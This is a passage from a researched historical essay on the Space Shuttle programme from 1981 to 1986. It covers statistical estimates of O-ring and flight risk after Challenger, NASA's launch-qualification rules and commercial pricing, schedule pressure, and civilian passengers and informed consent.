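They had records from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. The missing one was STS-4, whose boosters had sunk. For each flight they knew the temperature of the joints at launch and how many of the six joints between booster segments showed damage from hot gas. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some measured quantity. If *q* is the chance that a given joint suffers damage and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is

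ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

This gives each joint about a 14 per cent chance of damage at 60°F and an 82 per cent chance at 31°F. At 31°F, they would therefore have expected damage in about five of the six joints.

Each joint had two O-rings, so it could survive damage to one. For the joint to fail, gas had to erode the first ring and get past it, then do the same to the second. Dalal and his colleagues estimated the chance of each step from the flights and ground tests in which it had happened, and multiplied the estimates. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

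The two-digit estimate looks more precise than it is. The coldest flight in the data was 22 degrees warmer than the launch being predicted, and the data included very few cases of gas getting past a first ring. Unlike the people on the telephone, the three statisticians also knew that the cold joint had failed. But their main finding, that colder joints suffered more damage, does not depend on the exact number. According to the presidential commission, all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

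The people on the teleconference had missed this pattern because they compared the temperatures only of flights with damage, which took place on both warm and cold days. The flights without damage provided nearly all the evidence that launching in warm weather was safer, but nobody had thought them informative. A University of Waterloo statistics handout reprints part of the article to warn students against judging a trend from only some of the data.

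For the decision NASA faced that night, the damage found on the earlier safe flights was far more useful than the number of those flights. The unbroken run could rule out only an average risk above 12 per cent. The damage suggested that one cause posed a risk of that size on that particular morning, and that the simple remedy was to wait.

Analysts later applied similar reasoning to other parts of the Shuttle. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell writes that NASA invited her in 1988 to study some of the vehicle's systems. She chose the heat-shield tiles because astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office told her they were worried about the tiles.

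### A thousandfold disagreement

Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He looked for evidence to support the figure and found mostly assertion. In a February 1985 document, NASA argued that figures from uncrewed rockets did not apply, because with people aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

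Feynman's own estimate for the main engines shows how he thought risk should be estimated. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so engineers were clearly removing faults. Feynman guessed that at least one surprise might remain in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding known faults that had not yet been fixed. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the total risk at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. The managers they reported to claimed it was 1 in 100,000.

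Not everyone at NASA used the same number. Bryan O'Connor, who later ran the Shuttle programme, gave the agency's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Some officials distrusted such estimates altogether. Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, told IEEE Spectrum that "statistics don't count for anything" (*The Challenger Disaster*, 1989). Without a calculated probability, NASA had no common scale on which engineers and managers could discover that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand, though Willoughby was right if he meant that calculating a probability does not repair a joint.

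Estimates of the shuttle's reliability fell sharply after the Challenger accident. The Los Angeles Times reports that a study by the NASA contractor Science Applications International put the risk at 1 in 78. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment found that NASA's original design specification implied losing an orbiter on about one flight in 3,300. By then a NASA contractor had put the reliability between 97 and 98.6 per cent, and NASA's study for the launch of the Galileo probe had put the chance of failure between 1 in 36 and 1 in 168.

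The Office took 98 per cent as a representative figure for the Shuttle's reliability. At that rate, the chance of completing 34 flights without a loss is 0.98^34, or almost exactly one half, so at 11 flights a year NASA had even odds of losing another orbiter within just over three years. The chance of a loss before it finished building the planned space station was 88 per cent. The analysts told Congress that if the country wanted to send people into space routinely, it would have to accept that some of them would die.

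NASA did lose another orbiter, but much later than that. Columbia broke up on the Shuttle's 113th mission, after 83 more safe flights. If the reliability was 98 per cent, the chance of completing that many flights safely was about 19 per cent. At 99 per cent, the top of the range the Office thought possible, it was 43 per cent. So NASA may have been lucky, or the Shuttle may have been somewhat safer than the forecast assumed, and the record is too short to show which.

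### The risk in hindsight

As the programme was ending, NASA used what it had learned to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) began with the agency's latest probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine. She then changed the model to reflect the designs and procedures in use at important points in the Shuttle's history.

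Accounts of Hamlin's results differ slightly on the risk of the first flight, STS-1. A Florida Today article, excerpted by collectSPACE in 2011, gives a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her figure for STS-1 as 1 in 12. Hamlin writes that NASA had reduced the risk by almost a factor of ten by the end of the programme, which would put the risk of the last flights near 1 in 90 or 1 in 100.

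If the early risk was 1 in 9, NASA still had a 62 per cent chance of completing its four test flights safely. A very dangerous vehicle, like a safe one, would probably have completed all four. The chance of completing 24 flights safely was only about 7 per cent, based on the figures in Florida Today.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than falling smoothly as flights accumulated. It barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had fixed the faults that accounted for most of it. Benjamin and colleagues report that redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. The risk rose by about 80 per cent in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. This history suggests that flying alone does not make a vehicle safer. Experience made the Shuttle safer when people found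 an important fault and fixed it, and the two largest repairs each came after a crew had died.

Benjamin and colleagues also used her results to estimate what a careful risk assessment would have found at the time. To approximate what analysts would have calculated if neither accident had happened, they replaced the early risks of booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower values that NASA's latest model gave for the Shuttle of their own day. They calculate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what such an assessment would have found. If the true risk was 1 in 10, good analysts would have arrived at about 1 in 50. That would have been much more accurate than 1 in 100,000 but still too optimistic, because no model includes a failure that its builders have not thought of or do not take seriously.

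These retrospective figures are estimates too, and hindsight may have pushed them up. By the Florida Today figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three orbiters in its first 25 flights, but it lost one. Luck can easily explain the difference, since there would be one loss or none about a quarter of the time.

The whole programme provides a rough check on everyone. The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two orbiters, or 1 in 68. The table shows how many losses each estimate would have led NASA to expect over 135 flights:

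| Estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, as Feynman reports | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| NASA before Challenger, as O'Connor recalled | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| NASA's design specification | about 1 in 3,300 | 0.04 |
| Working engineers, as Feynman reports | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Contractor's study after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| Office of Technology Assessment's working figure | 1 in 50 | 2.7 |

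If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The bottom three estimates all fit the record. Two losses are too few to choose between them, since the record is compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22. An average also leaves out the change over time that Hamlin found. NASA's *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* concluded that by the end the Shuttle was "a very reliable vehicle in comparison with other launch systems", and that much of the remaining risk came from its basic design. The Shuttle could be reliable by that standard and still kill its crew about once in 90 flights, because ordinary rockets fail more often than that.

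### How many flights launch buyers ask for

Customers trust rockets after far fewer than 299 successes. NASA buys launches from private companies for its satellites and probes, and its policy directive 8610.7 sets out how much flight history it wants. Version D of the directive has three categories of rocket. Category 1 is for payloads whose loss NASA can tolerate, and a rocket can qualify without having flown. Category 3 is for the most valuable spacecraft. One way to qualify for it is to fly 14 times in a row without failure. A rocket can also qualify with six successes, or even three, if the company gives NASA's engineers more data and lets them examine the design more closely.

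The directive describes 14 consecutive successes as demonstrating 95 per cent reliability at 50 per cent confidence. The arithmetic is correct, because 0.95^14 is just under one half. But 50 per cent is a low standard of confidence, since a rocket that fails one time in 20 has about an even chance of passing. At 95 per cent confidence, 14 successes demonstrate only 81 per cent reliability, and demonstrating 95 per cent would take 59 consecutive successes.

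The gap is wider when people are aboard. For flights to the International Space Station under its commercial crew programme, NASA set the acceptable chance of losing the crew at 1 in 270 for a mission of up to 210 days. Demonstrating that by flying would take 808 missions without a death. Before putting astronauts on SpaceX's Falcon 9, NASA asked for seven successful flights of the rocket with no significant design changes between them. Seven successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 35 per cent. NASA calculated the risk of losing the crew on the first crewed flight, in May 2020, at 1 in 276.

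Buyers accept a rocket after only a few flights partly because hundreds of test launches would cost more than almost any satellite is worth, and the rocket might be obsolete before they were over. But buyers also have evidence beyond the number of successful flights. They can inspect the factory, test engines on the ground hundreds of times, and compare measurements from each flight with the designers' predictions. A Bayesian would treat this evidence as a well-informed prior, and a few flights would then serve mainly to catch large mistakes in it. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling*, worked out a method of this kind for the commercial crew programme, using the Falcon 9 as their example.

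The rules also deal with some of the other difficulties. Freezing the design makes the flights more alike, so that seven successes are evidence about one rocket rather than seven slightly different ones. The categories match the amount of evidence to the value of what is on board. But the rules cannot remove the problem Benjamin and colleagues identified, that calculated risks leave out whatever the analysts have missed. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for this. If experience suggests that the true risk of a new vehicle is several times the calculated one, its designers should aim for a calculated risk several times lower than the limit.

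NASA's 1982 decision looks less reckless by the standards the agency now applies to satellite launches than by the 53 per cent bound. Three successes and a thorough engineering review can qualify a rocket to carry a valuable spacecraft, and Columbia had four successes. That was too few for carrying people, and NASA had changed the vehicle between flights. A short record is also easier to accept for the Falcon 9's passengers, because their capsule can fire its own engines and pull away from a failing rocket. Shuttle crews after STS-4 could not escape during the climb, so their chance of being killed was nearly the same as the chance of losing the vehicle.

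## The Shuttle as the nation's main launcher and a commercial satellite carrier, 1982–1986

Reagan chose the Shuttle as the country's main launcher well before he declared it operational. On 13 November 1981, while Columbia was in orbit on its second test flight, he signed the White House directive *Space Transportation System* (1981), which made the Shuttle the "primary space launch system" for military and civil government missions. Agencies were to move their satellites onto it as quickly as practical.

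The White House's *National Space Policy* (1982), released on 4 July, made the move to the Shuttle harder to undo. Agencies were to design their spacecraft to use capabilities that only the Shuttle had. The government would keep flying expendable rockets only until the Shuttle could meet its needs. A satellite that filled the Shuttle's cargo bay, or needed an astronaut to service it, might then have no other way to reach orbit.

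### The Air Force asks for a second rocket

The 1982 policy allowed that "unique national security considerations" might call for special launchers, and the Air Force soon wanted to use this exception. Early in 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger adopted a launch strategy that called total reliance on the Shuttle "an unacceptable national security risk". Air Force Under Secretary Edward Aldridge asked for ten large expendable rockets, starting in 1988.

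Aldridge gave his reasons in *Assuring Access to Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984). A technical fault could ground every orbiter at once. The military also had the right to bump other customers from Shuttle flights when it needed to launch urgently, and it would have to do so less often if it had its own rockets. Finally, nobody was awarding new launch vehicle contracts, and important production lines were closing.

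The White House had hoped that private companies would take over those lines. In *Commercialization of Expendable Launch Vehicles*, it promised to encourage them but also kept the Shuttle open to commercial customers, so a company that built rockets would have to compete with a government vehicle whose price did not cover its costs. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by November 1984 the appeals to private companies had "fallen on deaf ears".

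NASA had a financial reason to oppose the ten rockets, because moving satellites off the Shuttle would increase the share of fixed costs that each remaining flight had to cover. Reagan settled the question on 25 February 1985 in the White House's *National Security Launch Strategy* (1985), which let the Air Force buy the rockets and launch about two a year from 1988 to 1992. In return, the Department of Defense would take at least a third of all Shuttle flights for ten years, or at least eight a year at the target rate of 24. A White House official told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that NASA had agreed to reach that rate by 1987.

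The Shuttle was never the country's only launcher, and some of the older rockets were still flying in 1985, but it was close to becoming the only one. The Air Force had ordered just ten new rockets, and nobody expected the first before 1988.

The Pentagon's *Assured Access to Space Initiative* (1985) quotes Reagan's space strategy on the need for a second launcher "to hedge against unforeseen technical and operational problems". Military planners might want such a hedge even for a mature vehicle, but the need was greater because the Shuttle was still in development. Engineers can ground a test vehicle for a year to fix a fault without stopping anyone else's work, but once most of the country's satellites depended on the Shuttle, grounding it would delay nearly everyone.

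### The price of a launch

NASA set its first commercial price in 1977, four years before the Shuttle flew, and kept it fixed while its cost estimates rose. GAO (1982) found that the projected cost of an average launch rose 73 per cent between June 1976 and September 1980, from $16.1 million to $27.9 million in 1975 dollars. GAO expected NASA to subsidize other users by $1.2 billion through 1985.

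The Columbia Accident Investigation Board writes that NASA offered commercial launches for $42 million when they cost more than three times as much, citing a March 1985 Congressional Budget Office study. Eric Hanushek, the office's deputy director, presented that study to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Eric Hanushek* (1985). He gave $42 million as the estimated cost of adding one more flight to the schedule, and the price as $38 million plus fees for facilities and insurance, in 1982 dollars. The board may have confused the two figures or included the fees. Either way, the price was far below the average full cost, which Hanushek put at $150 million.

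The full cost was so much higher than the cost of one more flight because most of NASA's spending on the Shuttle did not depend on how often it flew. NASA had to pay for launch pads, orbiters and thousands of staff in any case. If *n* is the number of flights a year, Hanushek's estimates for 1989, in millions of 1982 dollars, fit a simple formula:

average full cost = 42 + 2,592/*n*

The first term is what each flight added, and the second is that flight's share of the fixed costs, including development. The bottom row of the table extends his figures to nine flights, the number NASA flew in 1985:

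| Flights per year | Average operating cost | Average full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $84 million | $150 million |
| 18 | $98 million | $186 million |
| 12 | $126 million | $258 million |
| 9 | $154 million | $330 million |

A customer paying $38 million covered about a quarter of the full cost of a flight if the Shuttle flew 24 times a year, and about a ninth if it flew nine times.

Selling launches below average cost can still make sense. If an orbiter would otherwise fly with empty space in its cargo bay, any customer who pays more than the extra cost of carrying a satellite leaves the government better off. Hanushek pointed out that charging the full cost might drive customers away, and the government could then have to pay a larger subsidy than before.

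This defence of the low price depended on the cost of an extra flight and on spare capacity. NASA put the cost at roughly $28 million, but Hanushek thought it could be as high as $71 million. At NASA's figure, a customer paying $38 million more than covered the cost, while at the higher figure the government lost about $33 million. Hanushek also said that a price based on the cost of one more flight is valid only while the Shuttle has room to spare. By 1985 it had little, and NASA was flying as often as it could.

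### "We Deliver"

NASA's main rival for commercial satellites was Arianespace, which sold launches on the European Ariane rocket. The French space agency and a group of European banks and aerospace firms owned the company. According to Hanushek, Arianespace set its prices to compete with the Shuttle's and planned to win a third of the launch market over the next decade. American rocket companies complained that both NASA and Arianespace were selling launches below cost.

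In 1983 NASA named a sales brochure *We Deliver*, after the slogan of the STS-5 crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes the brochure's claim that the Shuttle was "the most reliable, flexible, and cost-effective launch system in the world". By the end of that year the Shuttle had flown safely nine times. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only a loss rate above 28 per cent per flight, so NASA could not have used it to show that the Shuttle was more reliable than its rivals.

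NASA had a better case for calling the Shuttle "flexible", because it could retrieve and repair satellites and Ariane could not. In November 1984 a Shuttle crew retrieved two communications satellites stranded in the wrong orbit and brought them back to Earth. NASA had proposed the rescue to the insurance companies that owned the satellites, and it planned and flew the mission within ten months. A later crew repaired another satellite in orbit.

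By the end of 1985 the Shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites and had 44 more commercial launches on order. This was a commercial success, although taxpayers heavily subsidized the price customers paid.

The price was about to rise. NASA had set it at $71 million a flight for 1986 to 1988. For later years, Reagan's space strategy called for charging commercial and foreign users the full cost, and the White House's *Shuttle Pricing* (1985) restated that requirement. In July 1985 Reagan chose an auction instead. The White House's *Shuttle Pricing for Foreign and Commercial Users* (1985) set the minimum bid at $74 million in 1982 dollars, below the average operating cost even at 24 flights a year. In Reason's *Further & More* (1985), Jim Bennett of the American Rocket Company, a new private launch firm, called this "a middling decision". He said the price would still make it hard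 for his company to compete, but he welcomed the auction as a step away from treating the Shuttle as the country's only launcher.

### One satellite and four flights

Paying customers had their own deadlines, and they asked for new launch dates because of engineering trouble, a shortage of money or a shift in the market. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA generally agreed to these requests and never imposed the penalties it was entitled to.

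One such request concerned Westar, a communications satellite due to fly in December 1985 on a mission called 61-C. Its owner asked to wait until March 1986. NASA agreed, and then had to find room for Westar on the March flight and something to fill the gap it left in December. Challenger's last mission, 51-L, was one of the flights that changed:

| Flight | Cargo removed | Cargo added |
|---|---|---|
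| 61-C | Westar | an HS-376 communications satellite |
| 61-E | a rack for small experiments | Westar |
| 51-L (Challenger's last) | an HS-376 communications satellite | Spartan-Halley, a satellite to study Halley's comet |
| 61-D | Spartan-Halley | none listed |

Each swap meant new work because NASA prepared every flight individually. It fixed the date, orbiter and main cargo 15 months before launch, the details of how the cargo would fit about eight months before, and the crew's timetable five months before. Engineers used these decisions to calculate the flight path, write the software and prepare the training. A late change could force one group to start again, along with every group waiting for its results. Changes made five months before launch raised the resources needed for a flight by about 30 per cent. Between April 1984 and Challenger's last flight, more than a fifth of major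 changes came less than five months before launch.

NASA's own choices sometimes made the problem worse. After an engine shutdown on the launch pad delayed a mission in 1984, NASA's customer services division wanted to put the commercial cargo on the next flight, replacing some of NASA's own cargo. Harold Draughon, who managed mission planning at Johnson Space Center in Houston, told the commission that NASA did not have to make this change and that it delayed the next three or four flights.

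Small experiments and passengers added at the last minute also took up time. Draughon said he spent more than half his time on unimportant late additions. He said he was working on "chicken eggs" instead of the rocket stages that would carry satellites to higher orbits.

NASA first planned Challenger's last mission for 2 July 1985 with a different main cargo and approved ten changes before it flew, according to NASA's *Mission Planning and Operations Team Report* (1986). The team considered this typical and found nothing unusual in the mission planning. The commission also did not find that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch on 28 January. The schedule pressure of these years was mostly a steady overload of work, which left people less time for each flight.

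### Nine flights a year

The commission concluded that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system, and that NASA would probably not have flown the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. NASA still aimed to reach 24 flights a year, but had postponed that goal to 1989 or 1990.

By the end of 1985 NASA needed an average of 67 days to prepare a returned orbiter for its next flight, instead of the 10 working days it had once projected. Making 24 flights a year with four orbiters would have required each one to fly every 61 days. With 67 days of preparation and about a week in space, four orbiters could make at most 20 flights a year, even if nothing went wrong and none left service for repairs.

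Spare parts were also in short supply. NASA needed 50,000 in stock by the spring of 1986 to support 12 flights a year, but only 32,000, about 65 per cent, had arrived. Managers had put off buying parts to pay for more urgent things. In October 1985 the orbiter programme needed $285.3 million for parts and supplies, and NASA cut that by $83.3 million. Putting off $11.2 million of purchases in 1986 would cost NASA $32.8 million over the following two years.

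Technicians made up for the shortage of spare parts by taking parts from one orbiter and installing them in another. Before Challenger's last flight they did this for 45 of about 300 parts it needed, from ordinary bolts to a fuel cell. This doubled the work, and each time technicians climbed inside an orbiter they might leave a tool behind or step on a bundle of wires. It also required an idle orbiter to take parts from, and in the spring of 1986 all four would have been in use. Horace Lamberth, who directed Shuttle engineering at Kennedy Space Center, thought the shortage would have brought the programme "to our knees".

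Staff time and simulator time were also short. Some contractors at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before a planned launch, workers mistakenly drained liquid oxygen from the external tank. Investigators named fatigue and shift work as major causes. In Houston, two ageing simulators could train crews for no more than 12 to 15 flights a year.

Hank Hartsfield called the Shuttle fully operational after flying on STS-4. In 1986 he told the commission that without the accident, crews would soon have run out of time to train, and somebody would have had to insist on delaying a launch.

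The country may not even have needed 24 flights a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) compared NASA's forecasts with actual traffic, measuring the cargo of all rockets in standard Shuttle loads. In 1979 NASA forecast 44 loads for 1985. It lowered this to 22 by 1983 and to 14 early in 1985. The actual number was slightly more than 12.

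The office blamed several forecasting habits. Customers did not account for their own delays and budget cuts. The military expected its satellites to wear out sooner than they did, and NASA assumed that customers would pay to use whatever capacity it planned. The 44 waiting orders proved there was some demand, but not that it would stay at 24 flights a year.

### Flying often and learning from it

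NASA had good reasons to fly the Shuttle often. Most of the program's costs were fixed, so doubling the flights from 12 to 24 a year would cut the average full cost per flight from $258 million to $150 million. Frequent flights also give engineers more data and more chances to find faults, as they did with the X-15.

Ground crews had inspected the X-15 after every flight, but by January 1986 Shuttle flights were following each other too closely for engineers to study the results of one before the next. NASA held the final major review for Challenger's launch on 15 January, while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit, so the review could not take into account whatever engineers would learn from it after landing.

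Mission 61-C revealed two problems. The orbiter's brakes had suffered major damage, a concern because Challenger was due to land in Florida, where NASA had suspended landings the year before because of brake trouble. The manager responsible for the brakes first heard about the damage the day before Challenger's launch and learned how bad it was two days after the accident. The boosters from 61-C also had a damaged O-ring in one of the joints between segments. Engineers finished inspecting the boosters four days after Challenger's flight readiness review. The finding reached a lower-level review at Marshall Space Flight Center the day before launch, too late for the formal review process.

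Knowing about one more damaged seal might not have made a difference, because managers had already seen damaged seals on many earlier flights and had come to accept them. The brakes are a clearer example of the problem, because the people preparing Challenger did not have the brake information at all.

The commission wanted a list of inspections that engineers must complete after each flight before the next could launch. The speed of their analysis would then limit the flight rate, but the commission did not conclude that NASA should fly rarely. A well-understood vehicle can fly again before anyone has studied its last flight in detail, as airliners do every day. Flying a developmental vehicle faster than engineers can study the results exposes more crews to faults that earlier flights might have revealed. It also takes engineers away from fixing known faults. Both effects fit Hamlin's later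 estimate that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights.

The schedule also affected safety equipment. In May 1986 NASA planned to launch two space probes, Galileo and Ulysses, from the Shuttle's cargo bay. If they missed their dates, they would have to wait about a year for the planets to line up again. Each would travel with a Centaur, a rocket stage full of highly volatile fuel that the crew would have to dump if they needed to return early. NASA's safety panel still had serious concerns in November 1985. A military version of the Centaur was to have extra safety features, but in the rush NASA did not approve them for the first two Centaurs. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them and make other improvements.

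The commission warned that "the word operational can mislead" and said it should not mean less care or fewer resources for each flight. NASA had planned as though the Shuttle would need less of both. It was relying on a busy flight schedule to make the Shuttle operational, although the Shuttle needed to be operational already to justify that schedule.

### The end of the commercial Shuttle

On 15 August 1986, almost seven months after the accident, Reagan announced that the Shuttle would stop launching commercial satellites. NASA would still honour some of its 44 launch commitments, but private companies would have the rest of the market. The Shuttle would concentrate on the government cargo that had built up while it was grounded. The military decided to launch its future satellites on expendable rockets, apart from the few that needed the Shuttle.

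Few rockets were available to launch the waiting payloads. A new one took two to three years to build, and the Shuttle was not expected to fly at a reasonable rate until 1989. The Congressional Budget Office judged that the country's launch capacity until then was "virtually nonexistent". The recovery began with the ten rockets the Air Force had fought for, by now called the Titan IV. Congress raised the order from 10 to 23 and approved a smaller launcher to carry four military satellites a year.

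The reversal also undid NASA's financial plans. NASA had expected commercial customers to pay more than the extra cost of serving them, which would help cover the Shuttle's fixed costs. That income would now disappear, while NASA had to develop a safer booster and replace an orbiter, at about $2.2 billion. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that NASA would need $14.0 billion more than the office's baseline between 1988 and 1992 to carry out its pre-accident plans. NASA would have needed most of that money after the accident whatever Reagan had decided about commercial satellites, and some of it was for a space station that NASA had yet to build.

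The office also compared a new orbiter with expendable rockets that could carry the same cargo through 2000. At four flights a year, the orbiter would cost $4.3 billion and the rockets $5.0 billion. At three flights a year the rockets would be slightly cheaper, and at two they would save $500 million. The Shuttle's cost advantage still depended on a flight rate that NASA might not reach.

In December 1986 Reagan adopted the Air Force's argument for a second launcher as national policy. His directive *NSDD 254* called for a "balanced mix" of the Shuttle and expendable rockets, so that the failure of one would not ground everything else.

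## Legislators, engineers and a teacher as passengers, 1983–1986

NASA had promised in 1972 that scientists, doctors, artists and photographers would travel on the Shuttle without special flight training. For the first two and a half years it flew only career astronauts. In November 1983 two scientists joined the crew of STS-9 as the first "payload specialists", people who flew for a particular experiment, customer or purpose and did not belong to NASA's astronaut corps. By the end of January 1986, payload specialists had taken 24 seats on Shuttle flights:

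| Grounds for flying | Seats | Who flew |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by a foreign government or space agency | 8 | Ulf Merbold, Reinhard Furrer and Ernst Messerschmid (West Germany), Marc Garneau (Canada), Patrick Baudry (France), Sultan bin Salman Al Saud (Saudi Arabia), Wubbo Ockels (Netherlands), Rodolfo Neri Vela (Mexico) |
| American scientists with experiments in Spacelab | 5 | Byron Lichtenberg, Taylor Wang, Lodewijk van den Berg, Loren Acton, John-David Bartoe |
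| Engineers sent by companies | 5 | Charles Walker (three flights), Robert Cenker, Gregory Jarvis |
| Sent by the American military | 3 | Paul Scully-Power, Gary Payton, William Pailes |
| Members of Congress | 2 | Senator Jake Garn, Representative Bill Nelson |
| Teacher | 1 | Christa McAuliffe |

Walker worked for McDonnell Douglas, which hoped to purify medicines in orbit. NASA had turned him down as a career astronaut, but he reached space as the company's engineer before many of the people NASA had accepted. He flew on three missions. An engine shutdown on the launch pad delayed the first, 41-D, in 1984, so he had seen some of what could go wrong.

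Garn chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled NASA's budget, and Nelson chaired the House subcommittee on space. In orbit, Garn and Walker were subjects in an ultrasound study of the heart, and Walker recalled that neither had much choice about it. Hoping to improve relations with the Air Force, NASA also offered a seat to Edward Aldridge, the Air Force official who had asked for ten expendable rockets.

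### The task force and the teacher

Alan Ladwig said in an oral history interview (NASA, 2017) that the shuttle passenger programme he managed began because James Beggs, the head of NASA, was tired of hearing from "self-proclaimed VIPs" who thought they should fly. Ladwig remembered that the names mentioned included the actors Jane Fonda and Robert Redford. Beggs had no procedure for such requests, so he passed the problem to the NASA Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers.

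The council's task force began work in early 1982 and reported in June 1983. John Naugle of the aerospace company Fairchild chaired it, and its members included the novelist James Michener and Richard Truly, who had flown on STS-2. According to NASA's *Latest flight brings transitions to the program* (1983), a summary in a staff newspaper, the task force found it "both feasible and desirable" to fly private citizens. It recommended flying no more than four or five before 1990. It wanted people who could describe the experience to the public, because the law that created NASA required the agency to spread information about its work as widely as practical.

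The task force said NASA would have to settle several legal, logistical and flight safety questions before any programme could begin. NASA's summary gives no estimate of the danger, but it twice mentions a concern that the public might see the flights as a "public relations gimmick".

Lobbying continued while Beggs considered the report. *NASA Advisory Council Report on Flying Civilian Passengers on Space Shuttle* (1983), a record in an Oklahoma archive, describes the state's congressional delegation recommending the journalist Jim Hartz for a seat.

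NASA created the Space Flight Participant Program in 1984. Under the rule it issued that April (NASA, 1984), an outside panel would rate applicants by how well they could serve a flight's stated purpose, and NASA would make the final choice. The task force had suggested a broadcaster, a writer or an educator. Most people expected a journalist to go first, but a committee of senior NASA officials chose a teacher, and Beggs approved the decision on 21 June.

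Reagan announced the plan to fly a teacher on 27 August 1984, during his re-election campaign. The National Education Association, a teachers' union that supported his opponent, called it a publicity stunt. The Shuttle had by then flown 11 times without a loss, which was only enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the loss rate was no higher than 24 per cent per flight.

About 11,400 teachers applied. State panels cut the number to 114, and a national panel of astronauts, educators and others chose ten finalists. The panel included a basketball player and a television actress, who were there to judge how a teacher might cope with fame. On 19 July 1985 Vice President George Bush introduced the winner, Christa McAuliffe, who taught social studies in New Hampshire. Barbara Morgan, an elementary school teacher, became her backup and went through the same training.

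A journalist was to fly next. NASA received about 1,700 applications and chose 40 semifinalists. Ladwig found the journalists harder to deal with than the teachers. Some did not want to attend NASA's briefings and said they would remain independent in orbit and not answer to the commander. NASA told them they would have to answer to the commander.

### What passengers heard about the danger

The task force thought a passenger would need about 100 hours of training, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that this would take two months. In 1981 Jim Bilodeau, who directed crew training at NASA, had expected payload specialists to receive a couple of hundred hours over four or five weeks. Payload specialists spent much of their training on their experiments. Michael Lampton, a backup for STS-9, estimated that only a fifth of his training was general, including firefighting and using emergency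 air packs.

At a conference in Washington in 1985, career astronauts Dick Scobee, Michael Smith and Judith Resnik spoke to the 114 teachers about risk. All three later died with McAuliffe on Challenger. Ladwig remembered that Scobee was blunt, telling the teachers, "This isn't something to screw around with, this is serious stuff."

One of the teachers later wrote in a book that the safety talk had been like reading the instructions on a bottle of oven cleaner. Ladwig was glad that this teacher had not reached the final ten. He evidently took the remark as flippant, but it may also describe how a general warning sounds to someone who assumes that the product is safe. The judges were also interviewing the teachers that week, so anyone who hoped to win had little reason to ask hard questions or dwell on the chance of being killed.

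Career astronauts also had doubts. Hank Hartsfield, who commanded Walker's first flight, described their worry about an emergency in orbit as "am I going to have to babysit this person?" Mike Mullane, who was on the same crew, wrote in his memoir *Riding Rockets* that flying non-expert passengers was immoral and driven by public relations. The astronauts also had a stake in who flew, since about 45 mission specialists were competing for some 15 seats in 1984. But Mullane and Hartsfield both came to approve of Walker, so they did not object to all outsiders. Mullane objected most to people who had no technical reason to be aboard.

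### Consent with the wrong number

A person gives informed consent only if they are free to refuse and have a fair idea of what they are agreeing to. The teachers were free to refuse. Each had volunteered, filled in an application of at least 12 pages and competed for months, and any of them could have withdrawn.

It is much less clear that they had a fair idea of the risk. Scobee's warning was honest, but "serious" could describe a risk of 1 in 100,000, the figure Feynman heard from managers, or 1 in 100, the figure he heard from working engineers. If NASA had flown each of the 114 teachers once, on separate flights, all of them would almost certainly have come home at the managers' figure. At the engineers' figure, there would have been a 68 per cent chance of losing at least one. At 1 in 10, roughly what Hamlin later calculated for those years, NASA should have expected to lose about 11.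 Someone might reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 but refuse one of 1 in 10.

When NASA selected McAuliffe in 1985, the Shuttle had flown only 18 times. Hot gas had damaged seals in the boosters on many of those flights, and the crew had no way to escape during the climb. NASA could have told passengers all this without statistics. Nobody could have given McAuliffe the figure that Hamlin calculated a quarter of a century later, and NASA's managers may not have known how far their engineers disagreed with them.

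Feynman thought the worst result of management's optimism was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle "as if it had attained the safety of an ordinary airliner". He suggested that managers might have exaggerated their figure to protect NASA's funding. *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes him as saying that such exaggeration "actually misled people". Alternatively, the managers might have believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

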